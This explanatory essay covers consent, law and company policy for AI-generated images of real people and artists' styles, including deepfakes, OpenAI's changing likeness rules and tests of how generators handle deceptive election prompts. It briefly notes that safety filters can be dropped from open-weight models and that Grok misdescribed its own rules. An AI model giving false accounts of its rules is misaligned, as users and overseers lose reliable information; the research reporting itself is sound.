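# When a generated image should satisfy the user and when a third party

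## Who has a stake in a generated image?

An image generator is a computer program that produces a new picture from a written request or changes a picture that someone uploads. Well-known ones include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the generator inside ChatGPT. The requester, who types the request, receives the picture and judges whether it is any good. The picture may also affect a third party who never asked for it, most often a real person it shows or an artist whose style it copies. The interests of the requester and the third party often agree, but when they conflict, someone has to decide how far to follow the requester's wishes.

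In a hypothetical case, a woman posts an ordinary photo online that shows her standing and smiling in a jacket at a staff lunch. A coworker uploads it to an image generator and makes four requests over a few weeks.

When someone generates a cartoon of a colleague for her birthday card, the person making the card saves an evening of drawing and the colleague gets a present. The colleague may dislike how the cartoon shows her nose, but she will see it on her birthday and can say so.

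In another case, the coworker sells protein powder on the side and asks for an advertisement showing the colleague holding a tub of it, thumb up, with a line of praise beside her. The coworker gains customers who trust the colleague's face. The advertisement uses her reputation to sell a product she may never have tried, and the customers spend money on a recommendation she never gave.

The third request is for the same photo with a swimsuit in place of the jacket. The coworker gets a joke or some sexual interest out of it, and the whole cost falls on her: a picture now exists that presents her body, or a body that passes for hers, in a way she did not choose. This edit stops just short of nudification, which means altering a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed. Nudification produces a non-consensual intimate image, a nude or sexual image of a real person that someone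 makes or shares without that person's consent. (Sexual images of children fall under a fixed prohibition, and no interest of a requester counts against it.)

Last, the coworker wants a portrait of the colleague in the style of a living illustrator, whom the request names. This is style imitation, which means producing new images that look like an artist's work without copying any single piece. The colleague may love the result, but the illustrator loses out despite not appearing in the picture. The illustrator sells portraits like this one, earns nothing from it, and has their name used to request a substitute for their work.

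The coworker may be equally pleased with all four pictures. Preference training starts from this kind of satisfaction and adjusts a generator toward images that people rate highly. But the coworker's satisfaction doesn't show how the pictures affect the colleague or the illustrator.

### The people outside the exchange

Five parties can have a stake in a generated image: the requester, the depicted person, the imitated artist, the viewers who later see it, and the provider, which is the company that runs the generator. The provider earns money from satisfied requesters and takes some of the blame when a depicted person complains. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) gives a broader list of six groups: developers, users, regulators, the people who made the training images, the people who appear in them, and other affected parties. An illustrator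 can belong to several of these groups. Her drawings may have helped train the model, its output competes with her work, and, according to Bird and colleagues, she may feel compelled to use it herself to protect her livelihood.

Only two of the five take part in the exchange. The requester sends words and perhaps a photo, the provider's system returns a picture, and neither has to contact anyone else. A photographer who wanted a picture of the colleague in a swimsuit would have needed her in front of the camera, where she could refuse, but an image generator can make one from a file alone.

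The third party tends to find out about an image late, by accident, or never. CNBC (2025) investigated the case of a Minnesota man who made fake sexual images of women but never distributed them. One of the women, a technology consultant, learned of the images only because an acquaintance had looked at the man's computer and found material that drew on the social media photos of more than 80 women. The acquaintance texted her while she was on a work trip. She told CNBC that after a conversation of nearly two hours, she was dazed and in a state of panic.

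In 2022, a stranger on Reddit offered a version of Stable Diffusion that drew in the style of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles. Baio (2022) interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*. The stranger, an engineering student, had not known Mengert's work before he helped another user with the project. Mengert said she would have refused if he had asked, and that "it felt invasive that my name was on this tool". She also could not have given permission for all the pictures he had used, because clients such as Disney owned some of them.

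### How a generator makes a picture

The most common design is the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). During training, a program adds random noise to a real, captioned image in many small steps until only static remains, and a neural network learns to reverse those steps. To make a new picture, the generator starts from fresh static and removes a little noise at a time, using the request to guide each step toward an image that fits it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a different design, an autoregressive model, which builds its output as a sequence in which each piece depends on the pieces before it.

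Under either design, a text prompt alone can only draw on what the model has already learned. The colleague appears in a handful of captioned training photos at most, compared with thousands for a film star, so typing her name will produce a stranger. When Baio asked the original Stable Diffusion for a portrait of himself, the result did not look like him, although plenty of photos of him were online. The model could draw Charlize Theron convincingly but struggled with Danny DeVito.

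The simplest way to put a private person's likeness, the features by which others recognize her, into a generated image is to upload a photo of her. In inpainting, the user marks a region of a picture and describes what should be there, and the model fills it in to blend with the surroundings. A face outside that region stays unchanged. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) notes that such a system needs no information about who the person is, because the photo supplies the likeness. The paper judged these edits fairly rigid at the time, able to change the area around a person but not to place her freely in new scenes. Edits have since become more flexible. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), users can change an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. This makes for a better birthday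 cartoon of a colleague, but it also makes her easier to recognize if the user puts her in an advertisement.

The other route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. DreamBooth, announced by Google researchers in 2022, teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures and ties that subject to a word the user can put in any request. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original model untouched and trains a small add-on to it, which saves memory and computing time. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that a LoRA of a particular person can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Baio fine-tuned a model on 30 photos of himself for about 40 cents and used it to generate pictures of himself as a Viking, a muppet and a Greek statue. The model of Mengert's style was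 trained on 32 of her illustrations and cost its maker less than two dollars. Unlike an edit, which yields one picture from one photo, a fine-tuned model can produce new pictures of its subject for as long as anyone keeps the file.

This kind of fine-tuning became widespread with open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it produces. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through the provider's website or programming interface, so the provider handles every request.

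### Where a limit can act

Anyone who wants to stop a swimsuit edit or a portrait in an illustrator's style can intervene in the training data, the model's weights, the request, or the finished image.

A developer can leave certain pictures out of the training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested this by training the same model several times on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. Models trained on a smaller share produced fewer unsafe pictures when given prompts designed to elicit them. Some unsafe output remained even when every image flagged by any of four automated judges was removed, and later fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures undid part of the benefit. Filtering also does little to protect the colleague, because the uploaded image already contains her likeness.

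Concept erasure can still change a model's weights after training so that it no longer produces a chosen person, style or kind of content. Methods differ in which part of the model they alter. *TEA* (2026), for instance, retrains only the text encoder, which turns the words of a request into numbers, and not the part that makes the image. Erasure suits famous actors and much-imitated illustrators, whose likeness or style the model has learned to link to their names, but it doesn't help private people the model never learned, because there is nothing to remove.

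Checks on the request and on the finished image usually rely on a classifier, a model that assigns a label or score to text or a picture. OpenAI built one that gives uploaded images labels such as "photorealistic adult" or "no photorealistic person". For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes checks on the words, the uploaded picture, the two in combination, and the result before the user sees it. Checking the combination matters because the staff-lunch photo is harmless by itself, and so is a request for a swimsuit on an imaginary person, but together they show that the coworker wants a picture of a real person in a swimsuit.

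These outer checks work only while the safety software stays attached to the model. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that a provider can keep its filters running on a hosted service, but once the weights are public, a user can run the generator without them. The effects of the developer's changes to the data and weights remain in the downloaded model, although later fine-tuning can add a person or a style. No classifier at any of the four places can determine consent from the pixels, because the photo and the wording would look the same if the colleague had asked for the swimsuit picture herself.

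### Making, showing and deceiving

An image can harm someone when a requester makes it, when other people see it, or when it leads those people to believe something false. Many disputes about generated images depend on which of these harms is at issue, because a remedy for one may not address the others.

The protein-powder advertisement deceives buyers into thinking the colleague recommended the product. A clear label saying that a computer made the picture would remove most of the damage. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) classes this as an epistemic harm, meaning one that makes it harder for people to know things. (A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that carries a real person's likeness.) The damage can extend beyond the people who believe a particular fake, because viewers who have seen enough fakes start to doubt genuine recordings too.

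Labeling the swimsuit picture as fake doesn't help the woman in it once it goes round the office. Showing it harms her even if everyone knows it is fake, because she still has to sit in meetings with people who have seen it. The harm can even begin before the picture is shown. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) distinguishes creating intimate fakes from distributing them, and treats threatening to do either for financial gain as a further act.

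People disagree much more about whether making an image can wrong someone if nobody else ever sees it. Bariach and colleagues hold that most harms from a generated likeness arise only with distribution, since the person who made the picture knows it is artificial. They except some sexual images, because creating them already uses one person's sexual identity for another's gratification. Kirkpatrick goes further, using a thought experiment from the ethicist Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman with technology that guarantees she can never find out and nobody else can ever see it. If he has still done something wrong, the wrong cannot consist in harm to her reputation, job or peace of mind. Öhman, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, observed that if damage to reputation were the only objection, a strictly private deepfake app would be morally neutral.

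Kirkpatrick compares private deepfakes to trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are away and disturbs nothing has wronged you without harming you, because you have the right to decide who comes in. A second comparison separates this wrong from deception. If a man owes you £50 and you forge his signature on a cheque for that amount, you have still taken a decision that was his to make. Kirkpatrick concedes that some people don't share the intuition about private deepfakes and see them as sexual fantasy aided by technology.

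McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, give a more practical answer to the comparison with fantasy. A fantasy stays in someone's head, but a deepfake is a digital file that its owner can share, deliberately or by accident, or lose to a hacker. This argument is about the risk that others will see the image, so it does not address Öhman's thought experiment, in which the image is guaranteed to stay private. For actual images it is probably the stronger of the two arguments, because it does not rely on a contested intuition and no existing technology can offer that guarantee. The man in Minnesota never distributed his files, but an acquaintance found them.

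When the injury occurs also affects who can prevent it. A social media platform can take down a posted picture or label a misleading one. Neither step helps if making the image is itself the wrong. In that case, Bariach and colleagues argue, only those who curate the data, build the model or run the generator can act.

The illustrator fits this scheme less neatly than the colleague does. One portrait on a living-room wall deceives nobody and costs the illustrator a single commission at most, so the financial loss builds up over many pictures, each nearly harmless. Mengert herself minded most that a stranger had built the tool in the first place, using her work and her name. He renamed it after learning how she felt, and two days later released another trained on a different artist's work.

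## When does a picture of a real person need that person's consent?

The colleague's birthday cartoon and the protein-powder advertisement start from the same photo, and she agreed to neither, yet few people would treat them alike. If an image generator needed her consent for every picture, her coworker couldn't surprise her with a card. If it never needed her consent, anyone could use her face to sell powder. Companies have tried several rules between these extremes, and OpenAI has changed its own more than once since 2024. (Sexual images fall under separate, stricter rules.)

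### What each side can claim

A person may object to a picture of her because it misrepresents her, because someone is using it to sell things, or because she wants a say in how she appears in public. Misrepresentation depends on what viewers believe. A realistic picture of a nurse asleep on duty could get her fired, but a cartoon of the same scene probably wouldn't, because viewers don't usually treat a cartoon as evidence. The commercial objection can hold even when viewers know the picture is fake. An actor who earns money by appearing in coffee advertisements loses a fee if a coffee company generates his face instead of hiring him.

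The claim to a right to control one's public image is the broadest and most disputed, since it would cover even a picture that deceives nobody and isn't used to sell anything. Kirkpatrick's comparison with trespass supports the claim, but without some limit, such a right would let a prime minister forbid caricatures.

People who request images have claims too. Satire needs a recognizable target, who is usually unlikely to consent. Journalists and history teachers sometimes have to show people who would rather not appear. Their case is weaker for a generated image than for a photograph because the scene is invented. The image can illustrate a witness's account, but it can't prove that anything happened. Private fun seems like the weakest claim, although it may well account for more pictures than the others.

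### Politicians, celebrities, private people and the dead

Politicians have a weak claim to control how they are depicted but a strong claim against deceptive depictions. In October 2025 Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, released an advertisement in which a generated Cuomo operates a subway train, trades on the stock exchange and washes windows high above the ground. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes other generated videos from the same week, including Governor Gavin Newsom's clips caricaturing JD Vance as an oaf. Unlike Cuomo, Vance had not agreed to be depicted, and a rule requiring his consent would have let him block the satire.

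That argument doesn't cover a realistic picture of a candidate at a meeting that never took place, because a voter might believe it. Campaigns had moved toward such pictures by the 2026 midterm elections. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports on attack ads whose subjects included defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

Some people in public life have few ways to respond to a fake picture of themselves. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI plays some part. A county clerk holds a public office, so voters may criticize and mock her. But she has no campaign staff to rebut a fake picture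 of her shredding ballots, and she may face angry strangers before anyone corrects it.

The commercial objection is strongest for celebrities, because a film star's face is part of what the star sells. Fans and critics still have a good claim to joke about a star's public conduct, as they do with politicians. A generator may barely be able to distinguish a parody poster of a famous actor from an advertisement that uses his face, because the difference lies in what the requester does with the file.

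A private person like the colleague has no public role to satirize or report on, so most of the usual reasons for making the picture don't apply, leaving only private fun. Asking her is also easy, since the coworker sits a few desks away. The birthday card is an exception because asking would spoil the surprise, the picture is recognizably a cartoon, and she will be the first to see it. These reasons don't apply to a realistic picture of her at a party she never attended, so the coworker should ask her first.

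The dead can't consent or object, and their relatives often disagree with strangers about what respect requires. After OpenAI released its Sora 2 video generator in 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store (Biometric Update, *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*). Other videos showed Princess Diana and Kurt Cobain. Zelda Williams called videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams, "disgusting" and "not what he'd want" (SiliconANGLE, *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood*, 2025).

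Requesters have a stronger claim when the subject is a historical figure. A teacher might want a picture of King speaking in a church where no photographer was present, and requiring permission for every historical figure would let estates control how much of the past is depicted. The grocery-store video has no educational purpose. Unlike an ordinary insult to a dead man, its realistic invented footage can also give younger viewers a false idea of someone they know only from recordings.

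### What the law protects

American law protects the commercial claim most clearly. The right of publicity lets a person act against unauthorized commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes, as Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?* (2026) explains for companies that use AI. According to Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, all 50 states recognize a common-law (judge-made) right of publicity, and about 30 also have a statute. The colleague could invoke this right against the protein-powder advertisement, but she would have a hard time using it against a birthday card, because the card isn't used to sell anything.

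An advertiser can infringe a person's right to control the use of their likeness or voice without copying a photo or recording. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car commercial. She had turned down the advertising agency, which then hired someone to imitate her voice. In May 2024, Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of appropriating her voice for Sky, one of ChatGPT's spoken voices. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress. FIRE's *Can someone own a voice?* uses the dispute to discuss how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to people who imitate others. Generated pictures raise the same difficulty, because a face can closely resemble a star whom the request never named.

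Courts have had to limit the right of publicity to protect art and satire. In *Comedy III Productions v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court considered T-shirts that carried an artist's charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, who were all dead by then. The court ruled for the company that owned the rights because the artist had not added enough of his own to turn the likeness into something new. A caricature is much more likely to pass this test than a skillful copy of a face, which is what a photorealistic generator is good at making.

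Politicians and other public figures get less protection from ridicule. The preacher Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* magazine over a crude parody advertisement about him. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that a public figure can't collect damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. Readers could not reasonably have taken the Falwell parody as fact. A realistic generated photo is harder to classify, because the person who made it may mean it as a joke, and someone who sees it without the caption may take it as fact.

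States have added laws on digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of a real person's appearance or voice. Project DISCO lists California, Tennessee and Washington among the states that regulate them directly, and 13 more that introduced bills in 2025. California's AB 1836 extends rights in a dead person's likeness to AI-generated replicas, and AB 2602 requires informed consent when an entertainment contract provides for a replica of the performer. According to Wiley Rein, states increasingly impose criminal as well as civil liability for certain replicas, and New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey have separate provisions on political media.

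A bipartisan group of US senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a right over highly realistic replicas of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. In September 2026 the law firm Wiley Rein still described the field as a growing set of state laws alongside older intellectual-property protections. Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025. Its amendment to copyright law would let people object to others sharing realistic digital imitations of them, with exceptions for parody and satire. Because the proposal concerns sharing, it would do little about a picture its maker never shares.

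Most of these rules depend on how someone uses the picture. But a provider has to decide whether to generate it before anyone uses it, and can only guess from the request whether it will end up in an advertisement, in a satirical post or unpublished. So companies have written their own, simpler rules.

### OpenAI's rules from DALL·E to Sora

OpenAI started with a near-ban on pictures of real people. In January 2024, before elections in the United States and Europe, it promised that DALL·E, its image generator at the time, would decline requests for such pictures, including those of candidates. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* quotes the pledge and reports that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had announced.

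*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) describes how OpenAI handled requests for pictures of officials. OpenAI blocked some requests. In others, it removed the officials' names before passing the text to DALL·E 3, so the requester received a picture, but the model was never asked for a specific person. These measures protected politicians from misleading fakes, but they also stopped a cartoonist who wanted a recognizable president in a clown suit.

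In March 2025 OpenAI stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures by default. Its new generator, part of GPT-4o, could draw many public figures from a text request alone. OpenAI kept its limits on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content and similar material, and said that public figures who did not want to appear could opt out. It cited educational, historical, satirical and political uses as reasons for the change.

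Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, defended the decision in a blog post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wanted the policy to apply equally regardless of status and didn't want the company to judge who is "important enough" to deserve protection, so the list would let anyone the models could depict decide for themselves. She also argued that AI companies give too much weight to worst cases. People inside OpenAI often asked whether better memes were worth having if someone could use them to offend. Jang thought the question was unfair because people would have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical disasters.

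Her argument from equality doesn't settle which default to choose. A rule that nobody may appear without agreeing first would also treat everyone the same and spare OpenAI from ranking people by importance. The case for opt-out rests on her other argument, that there is value in pictures nobody would have made if they had needed permission. This is true of satire. But the list also works poorly for satire, since a politician who dislikes being mocked can sign up as easily as an actor who dislikes being impersonated. To stop the impersonation and keep the satire, OpenAI would have had to distinguish between uses, which a list of names can't do.

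OpenAI's written rules were stricter about photographs. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, told users not to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Read literally, this forbids the surprise birthday cartoon. OpenAI's *Usage policies* also restrict the use of someone's likeness without consent. A later wording covers uses that could confuse people about authenticity, which would allow the cartoon but restrict a realistic fake. So for a time, a user needed consent to edit a photo of a coworker but not to generate an image of a president from scratch.

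Six months after the opt-out list, OpenAI chose an opt-in rule for video. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes an app that blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. Users who set up a cameo could let others put them in videos and control that use. At launch, Sora would not make videos of public figures from text, and OpenAI restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person. The company told CJR that it treated video differently from ChatGPT's pictures because hyperrealistic video and audio raised more serious concerns about likeness and deception.

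The opt-in rule failed early on for at least one well-known actor, Bryan Cranston. His face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI called the clips "unintentional generations", strengthened its safeguards and kept the opt-in policy. In a joint statement with Hollywood organizations, OpenAI promised better protection for people who had not opted in.

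Sora's opt-in rule did not cover dead people. OpenAI argued that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures who had died, but it let estates and authorized representatives object, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025. Videos of Michael Jackson and the television painter Bob Ross were still on Sora when TheWrap published *Protecting Your Likeness From AI*.

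By March 2026 OpenAI had loosened its rule on uploads to let users turn pictures of other people into video if they attested that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. People who had set up a reusable version of themselves, by then called a character, could choose who might use it, withdraw access at any time and delete videos that featured them. OpenAI also said it limited large changes to a person's appearance and embarrassing uses, even when the person had agreed to appear.

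These rules had little time to be tested. OpenAI published them on March 23 and announced the next day that it was closing the Sora app. AP (2026) reported the decision along with the alarm that Sora had caused in Hollywood. The app and website ended on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24, 2026 as the end date for the version that outside developers used.

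OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) treats political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations of company policy, as does the card for version 2.5. Neither card mentions the opt-out list, so it is unclear how much OpenAI still relies on it.

### Who has to act

An opt-in rule allows images of a person only after they agree, while an opt-out rule allows them until the person objects. The choice matters mainly because most people never change the default. They stay available to every requester under opt-out and to none under opt-in, not even requesters they wouldn't have minded.

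Under an opt-out system, the depicted person has to learn that a generator can produce her likeness, find the company's form and fill it in, then do the same for the next company. Famous people can pay someone to do this. TheWrap reports that talent agencies sent Sora opt-out notices on behalf of clients, advises entertainers to be proactive, and notes that King's estate had resources and an extremely well-known name. The colleague has no agent and may not know that the generator or its opt-out list exists. She has no reason to look for the list until a picture of her turns up.

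It isn't clear that such a list would cover the colleague. Jang offered it to anyone OpenAI's models could depict, which naturally describes people whose faces the model learned in training. The model can depict the colleague only when someone uploads her photo. In a comment on the post, one reader asked Jang what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures, and that question matters more for most people.

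An opt-in rule requires the requester or the provider to get consent, rather than leaving the person depicted to object. Asking a coworker or a friend is easy. Asking a politician for permission to satirize them is pointless because they will usually refuse, and for a long-dead person there may be nobody with a clear right to answer.

The provider also has to recognize people who objected, which is hard. It can easily block a name that appears in a request, but many people share names, and a photo of the colleague comes without one. To recognize her face, the provider would need to store a face template (a set of numbers that summarizes her features) and compare it with a template of every face that users upload. She would have to give biometric data to the company whose product she wants to avoid, and the company would have to analyze the faces of many people who never objected. OpenAI's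 usage policies forbid its customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

In a related dispute over text, an anonymous public figure asked OpenAI to correct or delete false personal information that ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI refused, saying it could not do so without affecting its ability to filter all information about that person. The European privacy group noyb filed a complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes the complaint and notes that blocking requests by name is possible but too cumbersome to be a lasting solution. A list of people whose pictures may not be generated would have the same weakness and would also have to cover faces.

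For uploaded photos, opt-in requires less information about people than opt-out. The provider only has to detect that a photo shows a real person, which OpenAI's photorealistic-person classifier already tries to do, and can then refuse or ask for proof of consent. It doesn't need to know who the person is. This advantage mostly disappears when a request contains no photo. To keep Cranston out of a video, Sora had to detect that a face it had generated belonged to a real actor, and it sometimes failed.

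An attestation like the one Sora adopted in March 2026 is a weak form of opt-in. A coworker who would make the protein-powder advertisement would probably also tick a box saying that the colleague had agreed. The box still reminds careless users that they need permission and gives the company a clear reason to suspend someone who lied. A character that its owner can withdraw is much stronger evidence of consent, but it only works for people who have an account.

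Opt-in seems right for realistic pictures of private people, who can't be expected to find opt-out lists they have never heard of, and the requester can usually just ask them. Neither default suits politicians, because they could block satire under either one, by refusing consent or by opting out. It makes more sense to limit realistic pictures of them in events that did not happen and to allow obvious caricature. The case for requiring celebrities' consent is strong in advertising and weaker elsewhere. A cartoon of a colleague can reasonably go ahead without her consent, provided that it isn't cruel and she can have it deleted.

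### What generators do when asked

Published rules are a poor guide to what a requester will get. In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at the scene of a protest. CJR reported these results for five named tools:

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | Allowed all fifteen people |
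| Meta AI | Declined only Taylor Swift |
| Gemini (Google) | Allowed realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Cuomo after an October update |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Allowed about half, including Vance, Kamala Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Showed a person only when the request tagged that person's cameo |

Grok and Meta AI both produced images meant to show Mamdani that didn't look like him, because of the models' limits rather than any policy. Gemini had been among the strictest tools in the Tow Center's testing until its October update. One of OpenAI's tools was the strictest in the table and another was in the middle, and both results fit the rules OpenAI had announced. But a protest is a mild test. A picture of Harris at a demonstration could be satire, an illustration or a lie, so the results mainly show whether a tool will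 depict a person at all.

Other tests have used plainly deceptive requests. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about that year's presidential election on four popular generators, and 41% of the attempts produced disinformation. Some of the pictures could have supported a false story about a candidate. In another early test, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, took 20 prompts from its database of false stories. Grok produced usable images for 16 of them, Midjourney for nine and DALL·E for two. DALL·E's low figure is consistent with OpenAI's near-ban on images of real people at the time.

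Prompts that researchers write to provoke a failure don't show how tools handle ordinary requests, so Greene and colleagues turned media references to the 2024 candidates into prompts. They sent these to three generators every week for the last three months of the campaign and found that the three companies had fundamentally different approaches to moderation.

The Brennan Center tested six generators in spring 2026 and again in October. Its spring prompts asked for scenes such as a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool produced convincing fakes. Some refusals were partial. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, the tool from the video company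 Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that, of the six companies in the October test, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring but now answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Two other tools had become more permissive. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April. Gemini's pictures were more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained, as EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes. The rest had changed little. Grok told the testers that its disallowed activities did not include election disinformation, but a chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence of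 xAI's actual policy.

Most of the scenes Ahmed describes show no identifiable person. The figure stuffing the drop box isn't a real person, so the picture harms voters and election officials in general without using anyone's likeness. ChatGPT's move to cartoons is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had tightened its rules on election fraud, but weaker evidence of how it treats images of a named candidate.

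NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) tested that more directly, also in October, and found that OpenAI's new generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings can be correct, since the prompts differed and the tests may have reached different versions of the product. A candidate who read only the Brennan Center's results would still have trusted ChatGPT too much.

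## Why are sexualized images of real people treated more strictly?

OpenAI changed its rules on depicting real people several times between 2024 and 2026, but it never allowed sexual images of them. Other large providers take much the same position, and legislators who still argue about digital replicas in general have found it easier to agree about sexual ones. Almost nobody thinks that a senator, who has to tolerate a generated cartoon of himself as an oaf, should also have to tolerate a generated nude.

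The reason is less obvious than it looks. If a requester makes a nude from a public photo and keeps it on his own laptop, he deceives nobody and sells nothing, so the usual objections to a fake picture don't apply. (Providers and the law bar sexual images of minors whatever anyone prefers, and everything below concerns adults.)

### The pervert's dilemma

The ethicist Carl Öhman built his thought experiment about a perfectly private deepfake to show that three beliefs can't all be true, a conflict he called the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent, but that an ordinary sexual fantasy about her is fine. Yet if she can never find out and nobody else can ever see the file, the deepfake and the fantasy don't seem to differ in any way that matters morally, since both are sexual images of her that someone has put together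 from what he has seen in public.

Öhman argues that the effort of making a deepfake, which might suggest worse intentions, doesn't explain why people object to deepfakes more than to fantasies. An elaborate fantasy takes effort too, and people would still object to a deepfake that took one click.

He argues that the private deepfake, taken alone, is no worse than the fantasy, but that the practice as a whole is wrong. It mostly consists of men making sexual images of women, and it helps to reduce women to sexual objects even if no single video does, much as a heap of sand stays a heap when you take away a grain. He thinks this is also why a sexual deepfake of Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush. In his view, sexual fantasy in general doesn't help to reduce women in this way, although the content of some fantasies may.

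Öhman is right about who appears in these images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. But his answer has an odd implication for the colleague from the staff lunch. It implies that if her coworker secretly makes a nude of her, he contributes to a wrong against women as a group without wronging her in particular, and that a man in her position would have hardly any complaint.

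The argument applies more strongly to the company that runs the generator than to the person requesting an image. The coworker can say that his one picture makes no difference, but the company sets a rule for millions of requests at once, so it is deciding about the practice as a whole.

### What the depicted person can object to

The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that spreading a sexual deepfake wrongs the person depicted. People have an interest in controlling their relationships, which depend on how others see them. From this interest, Story and Jenkins infer a right that others not tamper with their social identity. Someone who spreads a sexual deepfake violates that right by deliberately giving others an untrue representation of the person. Deepfakes are especially troubling because they are hard to doubt while you watch them, and a viewer who knows that a video is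 fake may still associate the person with what it shows.

This argument mostly doesn't apply when the requester keeps the image to himself. He may treat the woman differently after making it, but tampering requires intent, and he needn't intend to change how anyone sees her. Story and Jenkins conclude that making and privately watching a sexual deepfake is worrying but may not be wrong in itself.

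In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) call one of the harms virtual domination, in which a picture invades a woman's autonomy by showing her in sexual encounters she never agreed to. They point out that people who request deepfakes ask for particular women, including ex-girlfriends and acquaintances. Someone who only wanted sexual pictures wouldn't need a specific face, so part of the appeal seems to be power over the woman shown.

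The other is illocutionary harm, which a person suffers when someone wrongly forces her to say something. Rini and Cohen illustrate it with a story, probably untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson spreads a rumor that an opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson wants to make the man deny it, and doesn't expect anyone to believe it. A woman whose fake nude is shared around her office may likewise have to tell her boss and her parents that the body isn't hers, and she suffers this harm even if they believe her.

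Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that even making the picture requires consent. In her example, a hidden camera in a rented apartment records guests who agreed to have sex but not to be recorded, so the sexual image needs separate consent. She also argues that a deepfake is an image of a person in the same two ways a photograph is. People can recognize the person in it, and it has a material connection to them because it began as a photograph of them. Using either a person's likeness or their photo to make pornography therefore requires their consent.

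A skeptic can challenge the step from the hidden camera to the deepfake, because a hidden camera records something private and, as Benn grants, a deepfake doesn't. Benn replies that losing privacy wrongs people only when they haven't consented to it, so the real issue is consent. That explains why spying is wrong, but the skeptic can still ask why a deepfake requires consent when it involves no spying.

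The arguments give different results for an image that stays private, one with a label saying it is fake, and one that is suggestive without being nude:

| Argument | Never shared | Labeled fake | Suggestive, not nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman: degrading practice | Wrong only as part of the practice | Applies | Applies if such pictures belong to the practice |
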